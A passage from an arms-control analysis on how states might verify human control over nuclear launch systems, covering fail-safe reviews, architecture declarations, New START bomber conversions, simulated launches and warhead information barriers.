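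A similar exchange of unilateral steps on automation could still hold, but it would need more than a bare promise. Each government would have to prefer human control even if it suspected the other of cheating. The promise should concern something that either exists or does not, such as a connection from a computer to the launch equipment, because a promise to "reduce reliance" on software would have the same problem as Yeltsin's pledges to cut weapons by fractions. Each side would also need to give up something slow to replace. Removing a receiver or closing a specialised unit would leave more evidence than deleting code, if the state had no hidden substitute.

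The first step would have to be safe to take alone, as Bush's was. A government could announce that it had removed any automatic connection from one class of missile and invite its rival to do the same, losing little if the rival refused. Officials could then meet, as Obukhov and Bartholomew did, to explain what each side meant by "automatic" and which equipment the promise covered. These steps would make later contradictions easier to notice and give each side a description to compare with its own intelligence, but they would not amount to verification.

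### The case that unverified restraint breeds grievance

Promises made without agreed evidence can damage later negotiations. The United States destroyed its ground-launched tactical weapons, while Russia still has a large nonstrategic force and has refused to negotiate limits on it. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's numerical lead an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. He also criticised New START, which limited long-range forces until it expired that month, for leaving out nonstrategic weapons. A verified agreement in the 1990s might have given both sides a shared count, or at least led them to argue earlier and in more specific terms.

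A dispute over automation would be harder to settle. Russia could in principle open a bunker to show that it is empty, but no single visit could clear a government accused of hiding an automatic system. Suspicion could build for years, and the side that had kept its promise might conclude that it had been naive to do so.

But verified treaties also lead to disputes. New START had inspections and data exchanges until Russia stopped them in 2023. The State Department later reported that Russia had probably exceeded the limit on deployed warheads in late 2025, although it was confident that no large-scale breach had occurred that year. Both governments could at least start from a common limit and a detailed record built up over years of inspections, which they lack in the dispute over tactical weapons.

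The end of New START also shows how hesitant governments now are about informal restraint. Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides respect the treaty's limits for another year, and Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, which is close to a reciprocal unilateral commitment. But when reporters asked about an informal deal to observe the limits, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to PBS News' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

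The grievance argument is a reason to back a promise with as much evidence as possible and to say openly which parts of it are unverified, but it is a poor reason to refuse a step that a government would want to take anyway. If Bush had insisted on inspectors in September 1991, he might have avoided some of the later dispute over numbers, but the weapons would probably have stayed in the republics longer while diplomats negotiated over who could count them.

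## Disclosing command safeguards, from permissive action links to fail-safe reviews

A government can describe its own safeguards without waiting for a rival, much as Bush announced his withdrawals in 1991. An early example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and soon discussed them publicly.

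### A lock that was safe to describe

Many American nuclear weapons in Europe were then on allied bases under light guard, and anyone who seized one might have been able to use it. With a lock fitted, a thief would also need the code. *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) includes a memorandum that gave John F. Kennedy options for installing the locks in Europe, and it outlines a crash programme under his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In November of the following year, Kennedy (1963) asked for a summary of the procedures for using the locks.

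Some early locks had a single four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief trying one every ten seconds would have found the right one within 28 hours. Later models shut down after a few wrong entries.

Later accounts credit John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, with describing the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, partly so that Moscow would adopt something similar. *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* (Humphrey, 1962), an address to the last general session on 20 December, confirms that the symposium took place. There is less evidence for McNaughton's motive, though it makes sense, since Americans were safer if nobody could misuse a Soviet weapon. The Soviet Union later adopted unlocking codes, but its leaders were so attached to central control that they might have done so without the American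 disclosure.

American officials could discuss the locks on nuclear weapons with little risk because a good lock depends on the secrecy of its code, so an enemy who knows how it works still cannot open it without the code.

But the disclosure did not show which weapons had locks or how crews used them. American submarine missiles had no comparable device until the 1990s. Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks did almost nothing, and no foreign observer could have known.

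### The 1971 agreement

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 1 legally commits each country to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This wording lets each government judge its own performance. The agreement does not list the arrangements or provide for anyone to inspect them.

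Other articles are easier to check. Each side must notify the other before planned missile launches that will cross its borders in the other's direction, and must warn the other about an unexplained nuclear incident. American radars could detect a Soviet missile launched without notice, but not a lapsed safeguard.

Article 1 would also be hard to use in a complaint about an automated launch path. If leaders had switched the system on in advance, their government could argue that any launch was authorised. A launch caused by a faulty sensor would be accidental, but a complaint made afterwards would be too late. France made its own arrangement with Moscow, the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1976), in an exchange of letters on 16 July that year.

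### What the American reviews made public

A fail-safe system is one that does no great harm when part of it breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable*, a European Leadership Network brief (Berghofer 2025), recounts that the US Air Force used the term in 1958 for a rule that bombers launched on a warning would not continue to their targets without a further order, so they would return home if the radio failed. The term now covers any safeguard against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. A fail-safe review periodically checks whether those safeguards still work.

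The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have held fail-safe reviews across its whole system. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the first from 1990 to 1992. Her committee took briefings from outside experts, had teams play the attacker and recorded dissenting views. Its work led to more than 50 steps, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). The government released only a redacted report.

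Outsiders can follow one of those steps from start to finish. The committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the Pentagon's 1994 policy review and its 1995 statement to Congress both mentioned plans to add them to ballistic missile submarines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) concludes from secondary sources that the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997. The committee also considered devices that would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. The public record lists five options for these devices but contains little about what the committee recommended or what the Pentagon did. Even in the most open nuclear state, outsiders can trace a hardware programme that needed money from Congress but almost nothing else.

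The committee also suggested measures for Russia, including an overview of both countries' command structures and a shared lexicon of command terms. The lexicon would have addressed differences in how officials understand the same term. That problem persists today, as Chinese and American officials may mean different things by NC3.

Congress ordered a second review in its defence act for 2022, which was to be independent and similar to Kirkpatrick's. The reviewers finished in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. The Initiative is probably better informed, because it had worked with Congress on the review's mandate.

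The public has seen the order for the review but none of the findings, though the review is known to have examined threats from AI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), a summary of a workshop held that May, Biden's officials feared that if they published part of the review, other governments would feel obliged to publish theirs, and some would then refuse to hold one. Keeping the findings secret for this reason is reasonable if the aim is safer weapons, but it doesn't help a rival who wants evidence. The summary calls the continuing secrecy a missed opportunity in some ways. It also suggests that the American government might redo the AI part, given how quickly the technology has changed since 2024.

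### Efforts in other countries

In February 2023 a group of former ministers and officials, including former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, called on every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards. Workshops followed with experts from China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. None of those governments has announced a comprehensive review like the American one.

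The American and Pakistani experts and officials at the May 2026 workshop agreed that a review needs no treaty, verification or publication. They also endorsed two working rules from earlier talks: reviewers should not hold operational jobs in the nuclear force, and people who report weaknesses should not be punished. According to the workshop summary, only a few people in Pakistan see the risks across the whole system from day to day. This is a good argument for a review, but it also means that few people could vouch for its result.

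France's defence code sets out the *contrôle gouvernemental*, rules that assign responsibilities for nuclear weapons and separate the chain that secures them from the chain that would carry out an order to use them. Berghofer considers this proof that a state can explain its safeguards without giving away secrets, though French officials avoid the term "fail-safe" and say their system would not transfer to other countries. Britain has no single document of this kind. Berghofer suggests that it publish more about a little-known defence ministry group that appears to audit the country's nuclear deterrent for vulnerabilities.

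### A one-page architecture declaration

The French code suggests a more ambitious step, an architecture declaration that lists a system's parts, links and human decision points. A useful declaration could fit on a page, but it would need to cover network links, and the data diode is the most helpful device for that.

A data diode is a connection that can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light sensor, and a single optical fibre joins them. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot confirm each message as computers ordinarily do. The sender therefore repeats its data or adds extra bits that let the receiver correct errors.

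Intelligence agencies often point diodes inwards, so that reports can enter a secret network but secrets cannot leave. A launch network needs its diodes to point outwards, so that repair requests for missiles can leave but no warning program or other analytical software can send the network a command through that link.

The sample below is for an imaginary state with missiles in silos.

| Line of the declaration | Evidence that could support it | What would remain uncertain |
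|---|---|---|
| **Scope.** This page covers every way of launching our silo-based missiles. | Satellite images of silos and command posts; budget headings | Whether submarines and aircraft follow the same rules |
| **Functions.** Machines may receive, decode and display an order. People decide, authenticate and launch. | Training manuals; job descriptions; former crew members | Dormant software that could perform the human steps |
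| **Boundary.** No electronic link brings data into the launch network. Officers read orders on separate equipment and enter codes by hand. | Contracts for network equipment; site visits | Hidden cables; portable drives |
| **One-way links.** Maintenance data leaves the launch network only through data diodes. | Purchase records; a visitor's test of one unit | Whether the unit stays in place after the visit |
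| **Two-person points.** Two officers authenticate each order, and two must turn keys that one person cannot reach alone. | Staffing budgets; crew training; console layout seen on a visit; defectors | Whether a relay could imitate the keys |
| **Other routes.** Every back-up route also needs two people to act at the time of launch. | Flight tests; unexplained receivers in budgets; defectors | Whether an undiscovered route exists |
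| **Changes.** We will announce any change to these rules before making it. | Later contracts and retraining | Quick changes to software |

Training is the best evidence for the two-person line. Crews rotate, so many people learn the procedure over the years, and a government would struggle to teach them all a false one. Training reveals much less about back-up routes, which a small unit could operate without the crews' knowledge. Purchase records are weaker evidence than they seem, because a receipt for a diode shows only that the state bought it, not that anyone installed it the right way round. A visitor could test an installed diode by trying to send a signal back through it, a small-scale version of the physical demonstrations that arms inspectors have used for bombers.

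Some of this evidence exists only in open societies. Congress, for example, creates a public record when it asks for reports. Breaking Defense describes a bill that required a plan to act on the first annual assessment of the command system's resilience to cyberattack. A foreign analyst could check an American declaration against many such documents, but would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and defectors to check a Chinese or North Korean one. Exchanging identical declarations would therefore not give both sides the same assurance.

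A fail-safe review could narrow that gap a little. Independent reviewers with access to the secret system could compare it with the declaration and publish a single sentence on whether the two match. A rival would have good reason to doubt reviewers chosen by the other government. But for a false declaration to pass the review, the reviewers would have to miss the discrepancy or lie about it.

Governments would probably accept some lines more readily than others. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that authenticated orders and barriers that keep a compromise from spreading protect the commander's own control, so commanders have reason to want them. Commanders tend to resist rules that require someone else's agreement before force is used. The sample avoids most of that resistance because its two officers check only whether an order is genuine,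 not whether it is wise.

A careless reader could miss that difference. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, describes a belief among Americans that the secretary of defence could stop a reckless order by refusing to pass it on. Published law on the chain of command seemed to support this belief, but William Perry, a former secretary, confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary. A declaration should therefore state the level at which its two people act.

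### The attacker's map

Military planners will object that such a page tells an attacker where to strike. This trade-off between transparency and security is why inspections are so rare, and modern data collection worsens it. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that phones and other devices leave "digital exhaust", traces that can expose the people who run nuclear forces. A phone may exchange as many as 200 data fields with a cell tower. If an enemy learned from a declaration which post authenticates orders, it could search commercial data for the post's staff, then deceive or blackmail them.

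The reply is that states can limit disclosure to boundaries and rules. The sample page gives no locations, cable routes, frequencies, codes or unit names. An attacker who reads that no data enters the launch network learns that one kind of attack will be hard, which the defender may want him to know. The same was true of disclosing the permissive action link. American doctrine has also long stated publicly that only the president can order nuclear use, a far more sensitive fact than the existence of a data diode.

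This reply is convincing for most of the page but less so for the line on other routes. If the state declared that it had no back-up, an attacker would know that destroying the main command posts would prevent retaliation, which is what Soviet leaders feared when they built Perimetr. The sample wording avoids this by stating a rule for every back-up route without saying how many there are, or whether there are any. Outsiders therefore can never check the routes against a list, and can only wait for evidence of one that breaks the rule.

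Even that wording would be riskier for some states than for others. The United States has missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after the loss of its silos and command posts, so an enemy would gain little from knowing that people must act at every launch. The risk is greater for a country with a few missiles and one or two command bunkers, because an enemy could infer that killing a few officers might prevent retaliation.

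## New START bomber conversions and the demonstration of a removed component

Between 2015 and 2017 the US Air Force removed parts from 41 B-52H bombers so that the planes could no longer use nuclear weapons. It showed the first converted bomber to Russian inspectors, as required by New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces from 2011. Nuclear powers have rarely let rivals examine a change to the equipment that controls their weapons. The inspectors said they could not confirm that the change worked, and the two governments had not settled the matter when the treaty expired in February 2026.

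### What the Air Force removed

New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A bomber stopped counting if its owner destroyed it or converted it to carry only conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls the rules for destroying or converting bombers "far less demanding" than those in the original START treaty. Each country could choose its own method if the other could confirm the result.

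The Air Force planned to convert 42 bombers, 30 in service and 12 in storage, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) puts the final number at 41. Thirty are in the active fleet, ten are in storage, and the Air Force lost one in an accident. Another 46 B-52s kept their nuclear role.

The only public description of the work comes from a letter that Russia sent to Washington in December 2018, quoted in The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable*. According to the letter, the Americans had told Russia that they would remove "the nuclear code enabling switch and interconnection box", fit a plate to block the switch, take off cable connectors and cap the loose wires. The switch's name suggests that it helped to pass on the code that unlocks the weapons.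 Russia was not a neutral source, because it was complaining about the method, but it had little reason to misquote the Americans in a letter to them. The list also fits what outside experts had expected.

### What the inspectors could check

The Air Force exhibited the first converted bomber on 10 September 2015. The treaty's equipment list for inspectors included tape measures, torches, tamper-proof seals and radiation detectors, and the hosts supplied cameras. A radiation detector can find a warhead, but it gives the same reading for an empty nuclear bomber as for an empty conventional one. The Russian inspectors could use these tools to confirm that a box was missing, but not to learn what it had done. In a study of the B-52 fleet, the Nautilus Institute (2024) compares the electronics to "black boxes" whose functions the inspectors knew only from their hosts' explanations.

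Russia therefore had to trust that the missing parts disabled the bomber, that the Air Force had changed the other 40 in the same way, and that the outside of each aircraft correctly indicated what was inside.

Random checks can address doubts about the other 40. Under the treaty, inspectors visiting a bomber base could pick three B-52s and spend 15 minutes on each, according to Barksdale Air Force Base, which rehearsed such a visit. Suppose all 30 active converted bombers were at one base and three secretly still had their switches. Inspectors who picked three bombers at random would have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one of those three. Over six visits, which would take three years under the treaty's limits, the chance would rise to 86 per cent. But if the Air Force had hidden a substitute for the switch elsewhere in every aircraft, all of them would have passed every inspection.

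Anyone with a camera could check the outside of the aircraft. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a pair of fins on the rear fuselage that the converted ones lack, and the Nautilus Institute's researchers used photographs, many by amateur plane-spotters, to classify the bombers one by one. But a mechanic could remove the fins without touching the weapons controls, so missing fins did not prove that the controls had been changed.

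### The dispute over the conversions

Russia said its inspectors could not verify the conversion at the 2015 exhibition. It made the complaint public on 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's numerical limits took effect, and extended it to submarines. The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. The New Daily (2021) reported that in May 2021 Russia claimed the United States was over the limit by 101, counting 56 tubes and 41 bombers, plus four silos that the United States classed as training equipment.

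The United States answered that it fully complied with the treaty and that its procedures had made the launchers and bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons. It also argued that the treaty did not require an irreversible change, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

The treaty's text favoured the Americans. Pavel Podvig, whom the Nautilus Institute quotes, found the conversions "in perfect compliance with the letter of the agreement", though he thought Russia "has a point". The treaty gave neither side a veto over the other's conversion method, although Major General William Chambers had said before the work began that the method "has to be approved by both parties", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A country whose method raised doubts had to discuss and demonstrate it, but did not have to convince the other side.

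Russia's motives are open to doubt. The War Zone points out that Moscow has often responded to accusations of treaty violations by accusing others. But James Acton and Pranay Vaddi, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, write that Washington chose its method for the submarine tubes in good faith and would probably have made the same objections if Russia had used it. They recommend that a later treaty require a different method. American critics thought satisfying Russia would have meant giving up far too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argued that it would have required the loss of several Trident submarines and most of the nuclear bombers, or a comparable cut in land-based missiles.

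In its 2018 letter, Russia said it could consider an American proposal for "cabinet level political commitments" as part of a wider settlement. Both governments considered relying on such a promise even though they had a treaty, an exhibition and inspectors beside the aircraft. By May 2019 the offer no longer stood.

The United States and Russia soon lost the means to discuss the issue. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let the Americans resume them. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission, according to the Arms Control Association, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States began withholding its data in March 2023 and its notifications in June, according to the U.S. State Department (2025).

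Later American statements have strengthened Russia's argument that the conversions were easy to undo. A law signed in December 2024 allows the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear role now that the treaty has expired, with a deadline of the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter cite an Air Force estimate of $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each, and a programme official who called the work "relatively easy". This doesn't show that a converted bomber could have used nuclear weapons while the treaty was in force, but it does show why the Air Force might have preferred a method that Russia found unconvincing. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, called the bombers "a hedge against future uncertainty", and a government that wants such a hedge will avoid destroying equipment it may need again.

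### Tying a hidden capability to a visible feature

SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, had already addressed how to tell similar aircraft apart. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II* says the treaty exempted an aircraft of a heavy-bomber type if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

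The phrase "functionally related" matters because it ties the visible difference to what the aircraft can do. A tanker built on a bomber's airframe but without a bomb bay cannot drop bombs from inside, and a photograph from below would show that the bay doors are missing. To cheat, its owner would have to build the bay, which would change what the photograph shows. The B-52's fins are also an observable difference, but they have no such connection to its function.

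The conversion of the Air Force's B-1B bomber comes much closer to the SALT II idea. According to *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017), workers modified the external attachment points so that nuclear pylons would no longer fit, cut and removed wire bundles in the weapons bays, and destroyed the pylons. An inspector doesn't need to understand electronics to see that a pylon will not fit. Russia's list of 101 disputed items included no B-1Bs.

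For a command system, the task is to find a visible feature that an automated launch path either needs or cannot work with. Two key switches can be placed too far apart for one person to turn both at once. That distance is functionally related to the two-person rule but not to a ban on automation, because a relay could still imitate both keys.

A gap in the launch circuit would be better than the B-52's missing switch, because inspectors had to be told what the switch did, whereas anyone with basic training understands a broken circuit. For example, the launch signal could pass only through a metal plug that stays in a locked box until the crew has authenticated an order. With the plug out, an inspector could see the gap and test it with a simple meter. No program could send a signal through that circuit until someone inserted the plug.

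Even this design has two weaknesses. Engineers could run a second wire around the gap, out of the inspector's sight. The state could also order its crews to insert the plugs early in a crisis and leave them in, much as Soviet leaders would have activated Perimetr in advance. Military planners would also object that a lost or broken plug could prevent an authorised launch.

### What observers could learn from a simulated launch

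A state could also let foreign observers watch its crews at work. The United States already rehearses launches regularly. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The tests it lists include simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year and annual launches through an airborne control system. Where feasible, every flight test should begin with an exercise version of the emergency action message that would carry a real order. The armed services then estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid message, and to decode it, authenticate it and unlock the weapon within the time limit.

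These tests measure reliability, but some of the same steps would interest a rival. Russian or Chinese officers invited to a simulated US launch would learn very little from watching two launch officers turn their keys and seeing the launch signal follow, because a system that could also launch without the launch officers would do the same. The visitors would learn more from trials in which somebody does not act.

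| Trial | Two people are always needed | Automatic trigger fitted but switched off | Automatic trigger switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both officers act on a valid order | Launch signal | Launch signal | Launch signal |
| Only one officer acts | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| Nobody acts while the host feeds in simulated attack data | No signal | No signal | Launch signal |

A system with no automatic trigger and one whose trigger is switched off give the same result in every trial. The demonstration would expose only a trigger that the host had failed to switch off. A Soviet launch centre could have passed all three trials with Perimetr switched off.

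If one officer could not produce a signal alone and two could, the trials would still show that the path demonstrated, in the mode demonstrated, needed two people. Observers would learn more if they could choose the site and crew at short notice. The American instruction already aims for test weapons to form a random sample of the force over the long term, so the practice would be somewhat familiar to planners. A crew that fumbled a procedure it was supposed to practise constantly would raise doubts about whether the procedure was real.

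Observers would also want their own evidence of whether the signal had reached the missile. A lamp on the console depends on the host's wiring, just as the B-52 inspectors depended on the host's explanations. The host would worry that a foreign meter on the launch line might record more than whether the signal arrived. Specialised inspection devices try to solve this problem.

No trial of this kind could show that there is no other route. The airborne control system is a second route to the Minuteman silos. The United States could demonstrate that one too, but the observers would still have to take its word that there was no third route.

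A simulated launch also begins too late to show who made the decision to launch. The crew receives a message and checks that it is authentic. If a machine had composed the message and attached valid codes, the crew would follow the same steps, and observers would see two people in control of a launch that no person had ordered. Hayes notes that American planners also assume someone properly issued a valid order when they estimate the chance of a weapon reaching its target.

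Finally, the host would give away military information. Under the instruction, the airborne system's radio connection to the launch sites is satisfactory at 99 per cent and unacceptable below 96 per cent, but the actual performance figures are classified. Observers could time how long a crew needs to launch, and a failed test would reveal a weakness. The host could protect this information by using a training console that is not connected to any missile, but then observers would learn only how crews train, and nothing about the equipment they would use in a war.

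## Warhead information barriers and their use for command software

Any instrument that foreign inspectors bring near a nuclear warhead could also collect secrets about its design. Since the late 1980s, engineers have tried to prevent this with an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed output, such as a green or red light. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed almost thirty years of prototypes and found none that was both workable and widely accepted. That history is still the best guide to whether a similar device could check a program in a launch computer.

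Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 1,000 warheads. The other side has to know that the objects entering the workshop are warheads, because the state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep the weapons. An inspector could find out by looking inside, but she would also learn how the warhead works. The host wants to keep the design secret from an enemy, and the NPT forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. This is partly why inspectors under past treaties confirmed the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than warheads, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*.

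### Attributes and templates

Warheads give off radiation whose pattern depends on the nuclear material, its amount and its shape. An attribute measurement uses this radiation to check for properties that both sides have agreed a warhead should have. PNNL, an American national laboratory, listed six such properties for a storage site in Russia, including the presence of plutonium and a share of the isotope plutonium-240 below 10 per cent, which is typical of weapons material. The detectors that measure such properties can also collect classified data, so Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) put them behind an information barrier. An object that is not a warhead can have the same attributes, so a state with spare plutonium could put a suitable lump in a container, pass the test and keep its warhead.

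A template measurement compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick the reference from a deployed missile, reasoning that a state would not arm its missiles with dummies. Template systems can work with simpler detectors and finish in minutes, while attribute systems may need hours. But the device usually has to store a recording of the reference warhead, which is itself secret. Every later match is also worthless if the reference is false, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes.

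### An inspection with the UK-Norway device

Britain and Norway began to develop an attribute device together in 2007. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) describes an exercise in which Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of Torland and Britons played inspectors from Luvania. Torland had ten "Odin" gravity bombs and invited the inspectors to watch it dismantle one. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. According to the UK government, this substitute let the two teams discuss all the technical problems freely.

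1. Guards checked the inspectors' identities, made them change clothes and screened them with metal detectors. Escorts stayed with them, and they took notes only in numbered notepads.
2. The inspectors measured the outside of the bomb and its containers and compared them with Torland's declaration.
3. Under the hosts' control, a gamma-ray detector measured the object in its closed container. The control unit compared the reading with the agreed criterion and lit a green lamp if fissile material was present or a red one if it was not. The inspectors never saw the reading.
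4. The inspectors put seals on containers and photographed them, so that they could tell later whether anyone had broken in.
5. They followed the parts from temporary storage, through two stages of dismantlement, to a monitored store.

A green lamp meant that the container held the right kind of material, but the material might not have come from an Odin bomb. The participants called this the "initialisation problem" and did not solve it.

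A later version of the device measures real plutonium. It checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, because the host may regard the exact ratio as secret. If the threshold were 9, for example, an object with 94 parts of plutonium-239 to 6 of plutonium-240 (a ratio of almost 16) would pass, and one with 80 parts to 20 (a ratio of 4) would fail. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the developers tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014.

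Even a lamp reveals some information about the measured ratio. If inspectors could reset the threshold and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible ratios, and ten answers would identify one value out of about a thousand. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and ensure that nobody can change it.

In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles at a British nuclear weapons site, and the hosts had instructions to put security first. The inspectors received no building plans and no details of the container's construction, so they could not judge whether the hosts might fool a detector placed beside it. The hosts also supplied and attached the seals. Choosing seals at random "went some way to compensate" for this, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012).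 The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. Both countries had wanted the exercise to succeed, so inspectors from a real rival would probably have had even less confidence.

### Why each side distrusts the device

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and engineers call the process of providing this assurance "certification". A carelessly designed device might leave secret readings in its memory, and electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. British Pugwash (2012), a group of scientists concerned with arms control, illustrates a hypothetical design that blocks these signals by putting the electronics in opaque, grounded metal enclosures.

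The inspector has to be sure that the lamp reflects a real measurement. A hidden switch could turn it green whenever the host pressed a certain spot on the case. Giving the inspector this assurance is called authentication, and it conflicts with certification. After a measurement the inspector would like to take the device apart, but the host cannot let her because it may by then contain warhead data.

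Complex electronics make both tasks harder. One American prototype used five computers, and a successor ran on Windows XP. Britain and Norway wrote two versions of their device's software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level language, which needs a compiler. The other was in assembly code, which is much simpler to translate into machine instructions and so leaves fewer places to hide additions. The two governments stressed in 2015 that the device was still a research tool.

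Random selection eases the conflict because it lets the inspector dismantle devices that have never been near a warhead. Suppose the host supplies ten devices that should be identical. The inspector picks one at random to use and five others to dismantle. The host cheats successfully only if the inspector uses an altered device and finds no alteration in the five she opens.

| Altered devices among the ten | Chance that the cheat succeeds | Chance that the inspector finds an altered device |
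|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

With one altered device, the cheat succeeds whenever the inspector uses it, which is one time in ten. With five, there is a 5 in 10 chance that she uses an altered device. The remaining nine then include four altered and five sound ones, and the cheat succeeds only if the five she opens are all sound. Just one of the 126 possible sets of five is all sound, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 1/126, or about 0.4 per cent.

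A cheating host would therefore alter only one device, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of success. Opening more devices does not reduce that chance, but it raises the risk of exposure, to 90 per cent if the inspector opens all nine. If the host had to cheat with a new batch at each of three inspections, its chance of succeeding every time would be one in a thousand.

These figures assume that the inspector chooses at random, that nobody swaps the devices afterwards, and that she would recognise an alteration if she saw it. The last assumption is the weakest. If the host's factory had hidden the same chip fault in all ten devices and her laboratory could not find it, opening five would achieve nothing.

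The inspecting side could instead supply the equipment, which the host would then dismantle. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest that the host destroy all but two of *n* copies while checking them and that the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies only to a substitution that needs both. With ten copies, any particular one would survive 20 per cent of the time.

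### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind inspector. She hides the balls behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the host whether she did. A host who could not see a difference would guess correctly half the time, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The inspector becomes convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

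For warheads, the proposal relies on detectors that need no electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes each tube to enough neutrons to produce the "complement" of the warhead's image at that position. If the parties agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per tube, and the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 in one tube, the host preloads that tube with 700. A neutron beam then shines through the warhead onto the tubes. A genuine warhead brings every tube to about 1,000, the same total as if nothing had stood in the beam. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles in that tube brings it to 1,150.

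The random scatter in the counts must also be uninformative. Neutron counts normally vary by about the square root of their average, so a total of 1,000 varies by about 32. Adding the preload to the new exposure gives the same variation as a single exposure of 1,000, whatever the split between them, so an inspector could have produced a similar list of numbers without taking any measurements.

A cheating host might preload some tubes to match a fake. To counter this, the inspector randomly decides which set of tubes goes with which object, including the reference warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the odds for ten objects, one reference and nine fakes with matching preloads. The host escapes detection if the one genuine preload goes to the reference, a 10 per cent chance. Otherwise,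 at least one object is tested with the wrong preload, and they assume that the test misses this 10 per cent of the time. The total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, and a second independent round would reduce it to under 4 per cent. The host also risks revealing its secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of the image visible in the tubes.

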